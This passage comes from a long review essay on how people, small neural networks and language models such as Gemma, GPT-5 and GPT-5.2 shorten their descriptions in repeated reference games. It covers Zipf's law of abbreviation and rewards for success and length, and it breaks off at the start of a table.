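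Vaduguru and colleagues showed the listener the pictures again in a new order before each guess. If the pictures had kept the same labels, the listener could have learned that a familiar description means "Image B" without looking at any picture. The reordering confused the untrained listener, so they trained it on 250 artificial games assembled from captions. In these games, a later description of a picture is another caption drawn at random, and is no shorter on average than the first.

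Tangrams took more work because the speaker at first gave different figures the same description. The researchers trained the part of the model that processes images on 500 artificial games, using descriptions people had written in one-off reference games. They filled in the listener's guesses at random so that the speaker would not learn that guesses are usually correct.

The abstract's claim that the method needs "no additional human-produced data" is a little too strong, since people wrote the captions and the tangram descriptions. But the added data contains no human conversation in which the same thing comes up twice. The researchers also chose their training settings by the listener's accuracy, not by how much the speaker shortened its messages.

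### Why messages shrink when no pair compares two rounds

Every preference pair compares messages about the same picture at the same point in the game, so no pair favours a message for being shorter than the one in the previous round. The messages get shorter because a listener who has seen the earlier rounds can identify the picture from fewer words.

Here is an invented example. Two of the four photographs show red buses, one outside a church and the other on a bridge. The target is the bus outside the church, and the speaker happens to produce the same four messages in round one and round three:

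| Message | Words | Guess in round one | Guess in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| the red double-decker bus parked outside a church | 8 | right | right |
| the red bus outside a church | 6 | right | right |
| the red bus | 3 | wrong | right |
| the bus | 2 | wrong | wrong |

In round one, "the red bus" fits two photographs and the listener picks the wrong one. By round three, the speaker has twice called the target "the red bus outside a church" and the other photograph "the bus on the bridge", so the listener can work out that "the red bus" means the one by the church. The preferred message therefore shrinks from six words in round one to three in round three, although the program applied the same rule both times. The speaker also sees the history, so it can learn how long a message should be after a given history.

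The utility formula also favours shorter messages over time, even when λ stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues start from a standard model in which word meanings are fixed. In that model, "the red bus" has a 50% chance of success in every round because it is equally true of both buses. The logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69. If the longer message always works, the logarithm of its chance of success is 0, so its three extra words are worth adding as long as each lowers utility by less than 0.69 / 3, or 0.23.

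If the listener learns from the history and the short message's chance of success rises to 95%, the logarithm of that chance becomes −0.05. The three extra words are then worth adding only if the penalty per word is less than 0.017. A speaker with a penalty of 0.1 per word would therefore use six words at first and three later.

This explanation depends on the listener using the history. If the listener ignored it, the same message would be the best choice in every round, and the speaker would have little reason to shorten it. Training a speaker with such a listener would have tested this directly, but Vaduguru and colleagues did not do so.

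Their examples fit the explanation, though. In one game, two of the photographs showed kites, so the word "kites" could not tell them apart, and the speaker settled on a label without it. In a tangram game, the speaker's first description included "with triangle tail". It later dropped those words, and the listener still understood.

### Games with human listeners

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker model with human listeners and new pictures. Each person played two games, one with the model trained on success and word count and one with a comparison model, which was either trained on success alone or had neither kind of training. For photographs, the untrained model was the ordinary chat version of Gemma. After exclusions, 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams remained.

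The model trained on success and word count shortened its messages about photographs by 41% over the game, while listeners' accuracy rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages got 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. The abstract of Vaduguru and colleagues' paper gives the accuracy gain on photographs as 15%, including in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

By the fourth repetition of a picture, listeners responded 52% faster to the photograph model and 35% faster to the tangram model. Listeners get faster anyway as they get to know the pictures, so comparing speakers at the end of the game is more useful. On the last repetition, listeners responded faster to the model trained on success and word count than to either comparison model, for both photographs and tangrams.

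Part of the difference must come from having fewer words to read, because timing started when the message appeared. Shorter messages still save the listener time, but people did not seem to notice this with photographs, where they had no clear preference between the models they had played with. With tangrams, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

The researchers also recorded games between people. Nine of the 30 speakers in the photograph games, and six of the 12 in the tangram games, kept changing their wording instead of settling on a label. Listeners took longer to respond to these speakers. This gives some support to Hua and Artzi's untested assumption that new wording takes listeners more effort to understand, but these speakers also wrote longer messages, which may have contributed to the delay.

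The trained model's word novelty rate was low and fell further during the game, which means it shortened its messages mostly by reusing its earlier words. The chat version of Gemma kept introducing new words.

Nouns, verbs and adjectives also made up a growing share of the trained model's words, as they do in human games. People lose function words such as "of" and "the" largely because they drop whole phrases. Hawkins and colleagues checked this by counting the grammatical links between dropped words. The words were 2.77 links apart on average, compared with at least 2.90 if people had dropped words at random and at least 3.03 if they had mainly dropped function words. Vaduguru and colleagues report only the share of each kind of word, so their model may have dropped whole phrases as people do, or it may have just left out function words.

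When the tangram models always chose the most probable next word, all of them repeated the same description every time a figure came up. The researchers avoided this by having the models choose words with some randomness. Off-the-shelf models also tend to copy earlier messages, and the training had evidently not removed this tendency. The tangram models' shorter messages were probable enough to appear in sampling, but choosing the most probable word at each step still produced the old description.

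The tests also covered communication in only one direction, from a model speaker to a human listener, as Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*.

### Training on success or cost alone

Vaduguru and colleagues trained two more kinds of speaker from simulated games. For one, they ranked messages that had worked above messages that had failed, regardless of length. For the other, they ranked shorter messages above longer ones, regardless of whether the listener had understood.

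| Preference pairs based on | Message length | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success and cost | Falls by 41% (photographs) or 29% (tangrams) | Rises during the game |
| Success alone | Rises by 7% | Higher than with success and cost |
| Cost alone | Short | Near chance with photographs |

The speaker trained on success alone also had low word novelty, because it repeated entire messages. It had apparently learned that familiar words work, but its training didn't reward leaving any out, since message length wasn't penalized and extra detail rarely lowers success.

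The speaker trained on word count alone played only with model listeners. In the photograph games, the listener was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy with tangrams also fell. This shows that the successful speaker hadn't just learned to write less.

The researchers repeated the photograph experiment with Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Trained on success and word count, Pixtral cut its messages from 8.95 words to 7.74, or about 13%, in games with GPT-5-mini. Gemma's messages shrank much more, possibly because the researchers tuned the training settings for Gemma but not for Pixtral.

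Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, found the same effect of rewarding success alone in a different task. Their speaker, an open model called Molmo, had to describe one object in a photograph a single time, so there was no history to build on. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a message, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to produce messages that score well. People then listened to the descriptions and clicked on the object they thought was meant:

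| Speaker | Words per description | Listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Molmo | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Rewarded for final success | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| Rewarded if the listener's gaze reached the object at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Rewarded for each word that moved the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% |

Rewarding success raised accuracy by almost 11 points but made the descriptions longer. Wright and Suhr then took 0.05 off the reward for every token except the one that ends the message. In tests with a model listener, the penalty cut the length by about half, from 19.7 words to 9.5, while accuracy fell only from 61.9% to 61.1%.

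The last two trained speakers in the table had no explicit penalty for length. For these, Wright and Suhr trained a listener model to predict where a person would look after hearing each word. When the reward depends on how far each word moves the gaze towards the object, a word that doesn't move it earns nothing, even if the description eventually succeeds, which has much the same effect as a penalty for length. When they used a listener that predicted only the final gaze point and rewarded success, descriptions were again long, at 21.5 words.

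The drop to 4.0 words and the rise to 80.0% accuracy come from different speakers, although the abstract reports them together. The four-word speaker was barely more accurate than the untrained one. It was still an improvement because it used about a quarter as many words and listeners found the object about three seconds sooner.

### Counting words or counting surprise

All of these explicit penalties count every word or token equally. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) compares this with another way to define the penalty. In the study, T5, an older Google text model, is a speaker that learns by communicating with a more capable listener model, roughly as a child learns from an adult. The speaker writes a short summary of a text, and its reward depends on how well the listener can use the summary.

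The speaker became verbose when trained without a penalty, much like the speakers that Vaduguru and colleagues and Wright and Suhr rewarded for success alone. With a penalty for length, it left out function words, as in a telegram, and became worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. The researchers also tried a penalty based on surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which measures how unexpected each word is. With that penalty, the speaker's grammar stayed close to the original model's.

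An invented example shows why penalising length and penalising surprisal lead to different messages. Suppose "the" has a probability of 1/2 at some point in a sentence and "church" then has a probability of 1/64. Their surprisals, the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, are 1 and 6 bits, for a total of 7. If the speaker leaves out "the", "church" becomes less expected, and its probability might fall to 1/512, a surprisal of 9 bits. The message is then one word shorter but has two more bits of surprisal, so a length penalty favours dropping "the" and a surprisal penalty favours keeping it.

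Vaduguru and colleagues present the shift towards nouns, verbs and adjectives in their games as a similarity to human speakers that arose without human examples. A penalty on word count pushes a model towards such messages anyway, because function words usually carry the least information. But a fixed penalty alone would presumably make the model drop function words from the first round, whereas the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives grew during the game. The listener's growing familiarity with the descriptions probably contributed to this increase.

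Word count is a proxy for the effort of producing a message, and surprisal is a rough proxy for the effort of understanding it. A model trained on one may become efficient by that measure but stay the same, or even get worse, by the other. The T5 speaker also had only one turn, so the study can't show whether a penalty based on surprisal would lead to conventions over several rounds.

### What the pretrained model already knew

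Training on success and word count was enough to make Gemma shorten its messages, without added examples of people doing so. But Gemma's original training, which Vaduguru and colleagues could not change, must already have included such examples. The same must be true of the models later trained on television scripts.

The method also depends on what the model can already do. Preference pairs can make "the red bus" more likely only if it appears among the speaker's four samples. In this sense, the training selects from messages that the model learned to write from people.

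Training also keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps keep the messages readable. When Wright and Suhr trained one of their gaze-based versions without the penalty for drifting from the original model, its descriptions collapsed to one or two tokens. In the T5 study, an attempt to train a speaker from scratch on communicative success failed.

It is therefore possible that the pairs brought out a human pattern that Gemma had already learned. The speaker trained on success alone is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that playing repeated games is enough to bring out the pattern. It came from the same pretrained model and learned from the same kind of game, but its messages got longer. The speaker trained only to keep its word count low stopped making sense to the listener. Only training on both success and word count produced short messages that worked.

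That is difficult to explain as plain imitation. The model could still be imitating people if training for both success and low word count happened to favour the messages people would have written. But the trade-off between the two would then determine which human patterns the model reproduces.

### A cost the speaker never sees

The program that built the pairs weighed success against length, but the speaker may not. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that rewards shape what a model does without necessarily becoming what it aims for. It uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task itself, such as one that gets the reward for eating pizza without eating any.

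The essay is about reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE, which Wright and Suhr used. Preference optimisation works differently, but in both cases the word count affects the speaker's parameters during training and is not part of the speaker's input when it writes a message. The speaker can therefore learn to write "the red bus" in round three without any internal representation of the penalty for using more words.

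The speaker also didn't need to keep track of the penalty for words. Every word carried the same penalty in every training game, so a speaker that ignored it and learned which messages tended to win would do as well as one that calculated it. The chance of success did vary, depending on the pictures and on what the listener had already seen. The history included the listener's earlier guesses. To do well, the speaker had to use at least some of this information.

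A habit that fits the training is "use the fewest words that the listener will connect with this picture". It is more sophisticated than "shorten re-mentions", the rule that best fits the television-script models, because it depends on what the listener will understand. It could also lead the speaker to use more words after a wrong guess. Vaduguru and colleagues report only how messages changed over whole games, so their results don't show whether their speaker did this.

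But the habit is fitted to a particular penalty per word, so the speaker would keep its messages short even if long ones were no longer penalized. Vaduguru and colleagues kept the penalty the same throughout training and gave the speaker no sign of a different one in their tests. Their results could therefore have come from a speaker with this habit or from one that weighed the penalty against success.

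## Choosing short words: people, small networks and chatbots

In every human language that researchers have checked, the words people use most often tend to be short. In English, for example, "the" and "and" are much more common than "administration". The linguist George Kingsley Zipf pointed out this pattern in 1935, and linguists now call it Zipf's law of abbreviation. He thought it arose because people try to make themselves understood with as little effort as possible. The same trade-off between being understood and saving effort may lead partners in a reference game to shorten their descriptions.

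Psychologists have tested this explanation by varying how much effort a long word takes and checking whether people's word choices change. Other researchers have trained small neural networks that had never seen human language and so could not imitate people's habit of brevity.

### Why the pattern does not prove that anyone saves effort

Short words are scarce, because an alphabet of 26 letters allows only 676 two-letter strings but about 8 billion seven-letter ones. A language therefore can't give every meaning a short word without making many words ambiguous. It can keep messages short on average by giving the short words to the most frequent meanings, and some methods of compressing data work on the same principle. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues, 2017) lists 20 languages in which researchers have confirmed that more frequent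 words tend to be shorter. The same pattern holds for the calls of marmosets and for the abbreviations that Unix users define for frequent commands.

However, a process with no purpose can produce the same pattern. Suppose a monkey presses 26 letter keys and a space bar at random. The chance that the next word is "a" is 1/27 for the letter times 1/27 for the space, or 1 in 729. For "at", it is 1 in 19,683. Each additional letter makes a word 27 times rarer, so short words are more frequent even though the monkey isn't trying to save effort.

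Nobody thinks people talk like this, since speakers remember and reuse words. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025) argues that compression is the simpler explanation because it accounts for several statistical laws of language at once. But as Kanwal and colleagues point out, the law of abbreviation could still result from another, unidentified statistical process.

One experiment suggests a different way for the pattern to arise. In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive and communicative pressures in natural language*, Mahowald (2016) asked people to write a story about twelve alien creatures whose invented names had between 2 and 12 letters. Among the 59 writers left after exclusions, short and long names were equally likely to appear at first, but writers reused the short ones more often. The short names became frequent, perhaps because they were easier to remember. Writers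 weren't giving short names to things they already talked about a lot, since the names had no meaning beforehand.

### An experiment that changed the cost

Kanwal and colleagues tested Zipf's explanation directly with 124 people recruited online. The participants first learned names for two plant-like alien objects, one shown 24 times and the other 8 times. Half the time, each object appeared with its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon". The other half of the time, both objects were called "zop", which is four letters shorter but doesn't show which object the speaker means.

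The participants then had to name the objects themselves, choosing between the long and the short name each time. One object was still three times as common as the other. The experiment varied whether a partner had to understand the name and whether long names took longer to send, which made four groups:

- **Accuracy and speed:** Participants played in pairs, and each was the speaker 32 times. To send a name, the speaker held down the mouse button while the letters appeared, one every 1.2 seconds. "Zop" therefore took about 3.6 seconds and a long name about 8.4. The pair that finished fastest with the most correct picks would get a bonus.
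- **Accuracy only:** Pairs played the same game, but every name arrived instantly. Their goal was to get as many correct picks as possible.
- **Speed only:** Participants played alone and sent names letter by letter, with a bonus for the shortest total time.
- **Neither:** Participants played alone, and the computer recorded each name instantly.

With both pressures, the best code is "zop" for the common object and the long name for the rare one. Sending 32 names this way takes about 154 seconds, compared with 269 seconds if the speaker always uses long names, and the listener can still identify the object every time. Using "zop" for everything takes only 115 seconds, but then the listener can't do better than always picking the common object, which is right three times out of four.

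The four groups mostly behaved as their situations would suggest:

| | A partner has to understand | No partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Long names are slow to send** | Most pairs used "zop" for the common object and the long name for the rare one | Most people used "zop" for both |
| **All names are instant** | Most pairs used the long names for both | People tended to avoid "zop", though some used it for the common object |

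Only both pressures together reliably produced the efficient code, as Zipf's explanation predicts. Vaduguru and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models, whose messages became both short and understandable only when training counted both success and length.

Of the 40 people in the group with both pressures, 14 did not settle on the best code, and some even gave "zop" to the rare object. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that this happened by accident early in the game. If a speaker happens to call the rare object "zop" and the partner guesses correctly, the pair has started a convention, and changing it later would risk mistakes.

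If people simply use shorter names for things they have mentioned before, both objects' names should get shorter during the game. In the group with both pressures, only the common object's name did. The rare object's name stayed about the same length on average, although each speaker had to name it eight times.

A rule of shortening every repeated mention can't explain this, because it applies to both objects. When two objects could have the same short name, a speaker who wants to be understood can shorten only one of them. An ordinary reference game would hardly reveal the difference, since English has enough short phrases for all the figures.

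This is good evidence that people weigh effort against success. They had some help, because the instructions told them about the bonus and the screen showed how much time they were using. At least some of them also understood the problem well enough to describe it. One explained afterwards that "one of the objects had to use the long name" because both long names started with "zop".

### Networks with no language to copy

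The participants already spoke languages that follow Zipf's law, so they might have brought the habit to the experiment. That wouldn't explain why the four groups behaved so differently, but it means the experiment can't show whether efficiency would arise without any example of it. To test that, researchers have used small neural networks that start with random parameters.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained two such networks as speaker and listener. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols, which the listener used to identify the input. The inputs had no meaning except that they differed from each other. Some came up much more often than others, as words do. The most common one accounted for 13% of the trials and was 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Training rewarded correct answers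 and did not penalize long messages.

In the version closest to natural language, the networks had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, and a message could be up to 30 symbols long. Three symbols would have been enough for any input, because there are 1 + 39 + 39² = 1,561 different messages of up to three symbols. The networks learned to communicate almost perfectly, but nearly all their messages were close to the limit of 30. The most frequent inputs had the longest messages, which is the opposite of Zipf's law.

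To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at the networks before training. The untrained speaker chose its symbols at random. When the researchers made it use a different message for every input, its messages followed Zipf's law as long as it didn't have too many symbols. The common inputs tended to get their messages first, while the short ones were still available.

Training removed this pattern, apparently because of the listener. Even an untrained listener network's responses differed more between two long messages than between two short ones. The long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and the speaker had no reason to avoid them. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this to the people in the zop experiment who could send names instantly and kept using the long ones.

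They then added a penalty for length to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = listener's error + α · message length

With α at 0.5, frequent inputs got shorter messages than rare ones, and the average length fell from 29.4 symbols to 7.2. But the penalty also made it harder for the networks to learn to communicate. Fewer attempts succeeded as α rose, and in a version with 1,000 symbols, none succeeded once α was well above 1.

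Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, came much closer to the efficiency of human languages. They found that an ordinary listener relied on only about 3 of the roughly 30 symbols in a message, and that these were at the very end. The rest was padding. They therefore changed both networks:

- **An impatient listener:** The listener guesses after every symbol instead of only at the end, and training averages the error over all the guesses. A symbol that identifies the input early improves more of the guesses than one that comes late.
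- **A lazy speaker:** The speaker has a penalty for length, but only once the two networks can communicate. The penalty per symbol is accuracy⁴⁵ / 10, which is less than 0.001 at 90% accuracy, about 0.06 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%.

The delay gives the networks time to try out long messages before they have to shorten them. The following averages count each input as often as it comes up:

| Code | Average length in symbols or letters |
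|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic words | 3.1 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener (Rita and colleagues) | 3.8 |
| Constant length penalty (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Reward for success only (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 29.4 |

Rita and colleagues found that neither change was enough by itself. With only the lazy speaker, messages stayed close to the maximum length. The useful symbols were at the end, so shortening a message made the listener less accurate, and the drop in accuracy switched the penalty off again. This result depends partly on how they designed the penalty, because the constant penalty used in 2019 had shortened messages with an ordinary listener.

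With only the impatient listener, messages were still about 20 symbols long, several times longer than necessary, but frequent inputs did get the shorter ones. The networks therefore followed Zipf's law without any penalty for length, which is another reason not to treat the law as proof of an efficient code.

These networks had no human language to imitate, so they show that a speaker can develop an efficient code without imitation. But they aren't good evidence for the goal account. After training, the speaker always sends the same message for a given input and, like the speaker Vaduguru and colleagues trained, has no information about the penalty for length. The people in the zop experiment, by contrast, worked out a code for the incentives they had just read about.

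### Language models with invented words

Researchers can test a language model on an invented language that it hasn't seen in its training text. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3 70B, using made-up words such as "watopo" and "pikuku" for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. The study compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama models and 15 mixed pairs. All of them learned words for 15 pictures, then played four rounds of a reference game in which they could change the words during play.

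Human pairs picked correctly 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the last. The Llama pairs did well from the first round and then stopped improving. Their words ended up longer than those of the human pairs, but they didn't use the extra length to make meanings easier to tell apart. They reused words for different pictures more often, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. With only four pictures to choose from, a listener could often guess correctly even if a word had several meanings.

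In the mixed pairs, the words were closer in length and variety to those of human pairs. Llama evidently adapted to its partner. The people may not have noticed much difference, since 9 of the 15 believed they were playing with another person.

The experiment doesn't test Zipf's law, because every picture came up equally often. It also had no explicit penalty for long words. Typing and remembering words took people effort, while Llama was told only that communicative success was important. The result therefore resembles that of the small networks before they had a length penalty, although Llama was trained on plenty of text by people who do save effort.

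Newer models can invent codes from scratch. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, agree on codes for eight coloured shapes over 200 rounds. In the most reliable version, each model kept a private notebook, and the listener picked the right shape about 87% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the rules fixed the length of every message, so the models could not shorten them.

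### "Math" or "mathematics"

Another way to test for efficiency is to use pairs of real words with nearly the same meaning, such as "math" and "mathematics" or "chimp" and "chimpanzee". The short form is enough if the listener can almost guess the word from the rest of the sentence, but when the word is unexpected, the longer form may be worth the extra effort because it is harder to mishear.

Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues (2013) found in *Info/information theory* that people choose the short form of a word more often when the context makes the word predictable. As Mahowald's thesis describes, 58 people chose whether the short or long form sounded more natural at the end of a sentence. Some sentences were predictive, such as "Bob was very bad at algebra, so he hated...", and others were neutral, such as "Bob introduced himself to me as someone who loved...". When a separate group completed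 the sentences freely, they used one of the two forms 52% of the time in predictive sentences and 2% of the time in neutral ones. In the main experiment, people chose the short form in 67% of predictive sentences and 56% of neutral ones.

The same pattern exists in ordinary text. For 18 of 22 pairs in a large collection of text from Google, the long form was harder than the short form to predict from the two preceding words. A language model could therefore learn the pattern by imitation.

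Not everyone agrees that people are saving effort here. In *A chimpanzee by any other name*, Jacobs and MacDonald (2023) collected ratings from 90 people on 380 sentences. The frequency of the other words in the sentence, including those after the gap, helped explain which form people preferred, but the word's predictability according to a language model did not. They suggest that people match the style of the sentence, so someone who writes that primatologists "hypothesize" something will also write "chimpanzees", however easy the word is to guess.

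On this view, people may have preferred "math" for Bob's trouble with algebra because that sentence sounds more casual than the one in which he introduces himself. The objection is reasonable, but the new sentences may not have been an ideal test of predictability. Jacobs and MacDonald wrote them to favour one form or the other, not to contrast a word people could guess half the time with one they could hardly guess. They also mention that others have replicated the original result with different words and languages. *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task* reports the effect with an invented language, whose words have no formal or casual associations from everyday use. Style and predictability probably both affect which form people choose.

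Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave the test to two early chatbots. These were the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The chatbots answered each question 1,000 times:

| | Short form in predictive sentences | Short form in neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People (2013) | 67% | 56% |
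| ChatGPT | 26% | 20% |
| Vicuna | 31% | 31% |

Neither chatbot showed a statistically significant difference, and Cai and colleagues conclude that both differ from people in this respect. This was one of only two experiments, out of 12, in which ChatGPT did not resemble people.

This conclusion seems too strong for ChatGPT. Its odds of choosing the short form were about 1.4 times as high in predictive sentences as in neutral ones, compared with about 1.6 times for people. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as people's. Vicuna's interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.3, which makes a human-sized effect unlikely.

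Both chatbots also chose the long form much more often than people did, but this overall preference is separate from efficiency, which depends on adapting word choice to context. A speaker who always says "math" doesn't adapt any more than one who always says "mathematics".

Both chatbots are now very old. *HLB* (2024) included the same test among ten experiments comparing language models with people, but it predates the models of 2025 and 2026. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on those models, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

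Still, Vicuna's result is a problem for a simple version of the imitation account. A model trained to predict human text should have learned that "math" is more likely after a sentence about algebra. Vicuna may have learned this without showing it, because choosing between two numbered options differs from writing a sentence, and chatbot training may have made its style more formal. But training on a lot of efficient text was apparently not enough to make its choices efficient in this test, while the small networks developed efficient codes without training on any text, once their training penalized length.

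## GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 paired with people and with copies of themselves

Choosing between "math" and "mathematics" is a single decision, with no partner and no shared history. Two studies have tested much newer models in full repeated reference games, with people or copies of themselves as partners. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.2 shortened its messages much until someone told it how. The accuracy results for pairs of models seem contradictory, because GPT-5 became almost perfectly accurate during the game while GPT-5.2 became less accurate.

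In 2024, Hua and Artzi had already found that models did better as listeners than as speakers. As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds than in earlier ones. To test the models as listeners, they replayed messages from recorded games between people. When the models saw the pictures once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% accuracy by the end, even though the human speakers' messages had become very short. When the models got each message without the history, their accuracy fell slightly over the game; GPT-4's fell from 87.5% to 83.8%. The short messages were harder to understand by themselves, and the models used the earlier rounds to interpret them.

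Showing the pictures once made the task easier, because each picture kept its label. When the pictures came in a new order for every message, GPT-4 stayed at about 90% and did not improve significantly.

### Fifty turns with tangrams

Jones and colleagues paired people with people, people with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with itself. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams that looked like human figures. They took 50 turns, in five rounds of ten figures, and swapped the roles of speaker and listener after every turn. The speaker sent one description, and the listener picked a figure without any discussion. Both then saw the target and the listener's choice.

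GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus notes on how to format its answers. Jones and colleagues set its reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering) to "low". They kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap with the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
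| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice people's by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The GPT-5 pairs reached 86% accuracy in the second round and 99% by the fourth. Jones and colleagues point out that the pairs' accuracy was low at first, so being the same model wasn't enough for the two copies to understand each other's descriptions. They must have learned from earlier turns what the descriptions referred to.

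However, the GPT-5 pairs shortened their descriptions by only about 3%, while people shortened theirs by 70%. In the last round, the GPT-5 pairs used 50 more words per description than people did and were six percentage points more accurate. If the extra words accounted for the whole difference, each one raised the chance of success by 0.12 percentage points. Under the utility formula, they would then be worth adding only if λ was below 0.0012 per word.

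The overlap scores make GPT-5's wording look more stable, compared with people's, than it was. Jones and colleagues divided the number of words that two descriptions shared by the number of different words across the two. If a speaker shortens a description of ten different words to two of those words, the score is 0.2, even though the speaker used no new words. A speaker that repeats all ten words scores 1. Shortening therefore lowered people's overlap scores, whereas the word novelty measure ignores dropped words.

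When GPT-5 played with a copy of itself, descriptions were more similar to the previous one for the same figure if the listener had understood that one. The same was true of human pairs, and of mixed pairs when the person was the speaker. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity.

The mixed pairs did worst. In some games, the person proposed a short label and GPT-5 didn't adopt it. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so they seem to have put in more effort when their partner had trouble understanding. That fits the principle of least collaborative effort, but the longer messages also left these pairs with fewer short labels to agree on.

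### Short messages that people did not understand

The mixed pairs might have failed because GPT-5 and people describe figures differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model sort the descriptions. Between people, 68% were comparisons, such as "the ice skater", and 12% described geometric shapes. Between copies of GPT-5, 5% were comparisons, 38% described shapes and 57% combined the two. A listener who sees a skater may find it hard to match the figure with a list of triangles and diamonds, and such a list doesn't suggest an obvious short name.

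In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 a "Humanlike" prompt with instructions to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them as the game went on. They had adjusted the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked like people's and shrank in a similar way. For example, one description started as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of the shapes that made up the head, arms and legs, and ended as just "leaping dancer".

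This time, 32 pairs of people played the game, 39 people played with GPT-5 under the original prompt, and another 39 played with it under the Humanlike prompt. Under the Humanlike prompt, conversations in the mixed pairs superficially resembled those between people, with messages about as short and a similar mix of comparisons and shapes. Of the people in these pairs, 59% believed their partner was human, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for actual human partners.

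But these pairs were still much less accurate than pairs of people, and they reused less of each other's wording. They were more accurate with the Humanlike prompt than with the original prompt, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04).

With the Humanlike prompt, GPT-5 wrote messages about as long as a person's, but they were less likely to succeed, so they had lower utility under the formula. Measuring only message length would have missed this difference in efficiency. People usually shorten a description after a correct pick, so they have some evidence that the listener will understand the short version. GPT-5 had instructions in the Humanlike prompt to shorten its descriptions as the game went on, whether or not it had such evidence.

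Jones and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to message length doesn't explain why mixed pairs fail. This goes too far, because the prompt changed only message length, and a model can follow an instruction to be brief without being sensitive to how many words the listener needs. The experiment does show that long messages weren't the only problem.

Jones and colleagues' explanation is that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on a label. In support of this, copies of GPT-5 with the Humanlike prompt did very well together, with short messages, stable wording and high accuracy. But the researchers had not preregistered that comparison, and they had developed the prompt on games of exactly this kind.

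GPT-5's performance as a listener may also explain part of the gap. The accuracy of the mixed pairs combines turns in which GPT-5 described a figure with turns in which it had to identify one from a person's description. If it often couldn't tell which tangram a person meant by "the skater", accuracy would be low even if its own descriptions were fine.

### Twelve baskets and free conversation

Zeng and colleagues used pictures of baskets, which are harder to liken to something else. The speaker saw 12 baskets in a particular order and described them one at a time. The listener had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. The two could chat freely, kept the same roles for all four rounds, and saw their mistakes after each round.

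The study included 89 pairs:

- 32 pairs of people
- 22 pairs with a human speaker and GPT-5.2 as the listener
- 17 pairs with GPT-5.2 as the speaker and a human listener
- 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 with itself

Zeng and colleagues set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none" so it would reply quickly, as people do in conversation. They also told it to be "concise but informative" and to prefer short turns.

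Human pairs improved from about 80% accuracy to over 90%, and their conversations got shorter. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for an animal-shaped basket, using words the listener had contributed. Another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which doesn't describe its appearance and makes sense only to someone who was there.

The GPT-5.2 pairs started at 92.2% and fell to 76.6% by the fourth round. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as people, and 1,384 in the last, or 115 per basket. In one game, the speaker described a picnic basket's open lid and tall central strap in as much detail in the fourth round as in the first.

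Some of these words came from the listener. A human listener usually answered "got it" or "done", while GPT-5.2 often repeated the whole description, such as "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", and kept asking for confirmation. The speaker's descriptions alone still totaled 446 content words, or about 37 per basket, in both the first and the last round.

With a human listener, GPT-5.2 did even worse as a speaker. Accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the wrong basket, went through the baskets in the wrong order, or used new words for baskets the listener already knew. Some listeners asked questions at first, then appeared to give up. When the person was the speaker, accuracy was the lowest of any group in the first round and did not improve, although these pairs used the most words.

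Zeng and colleagues then tried other settings and other models, with at most two games for each combination:

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
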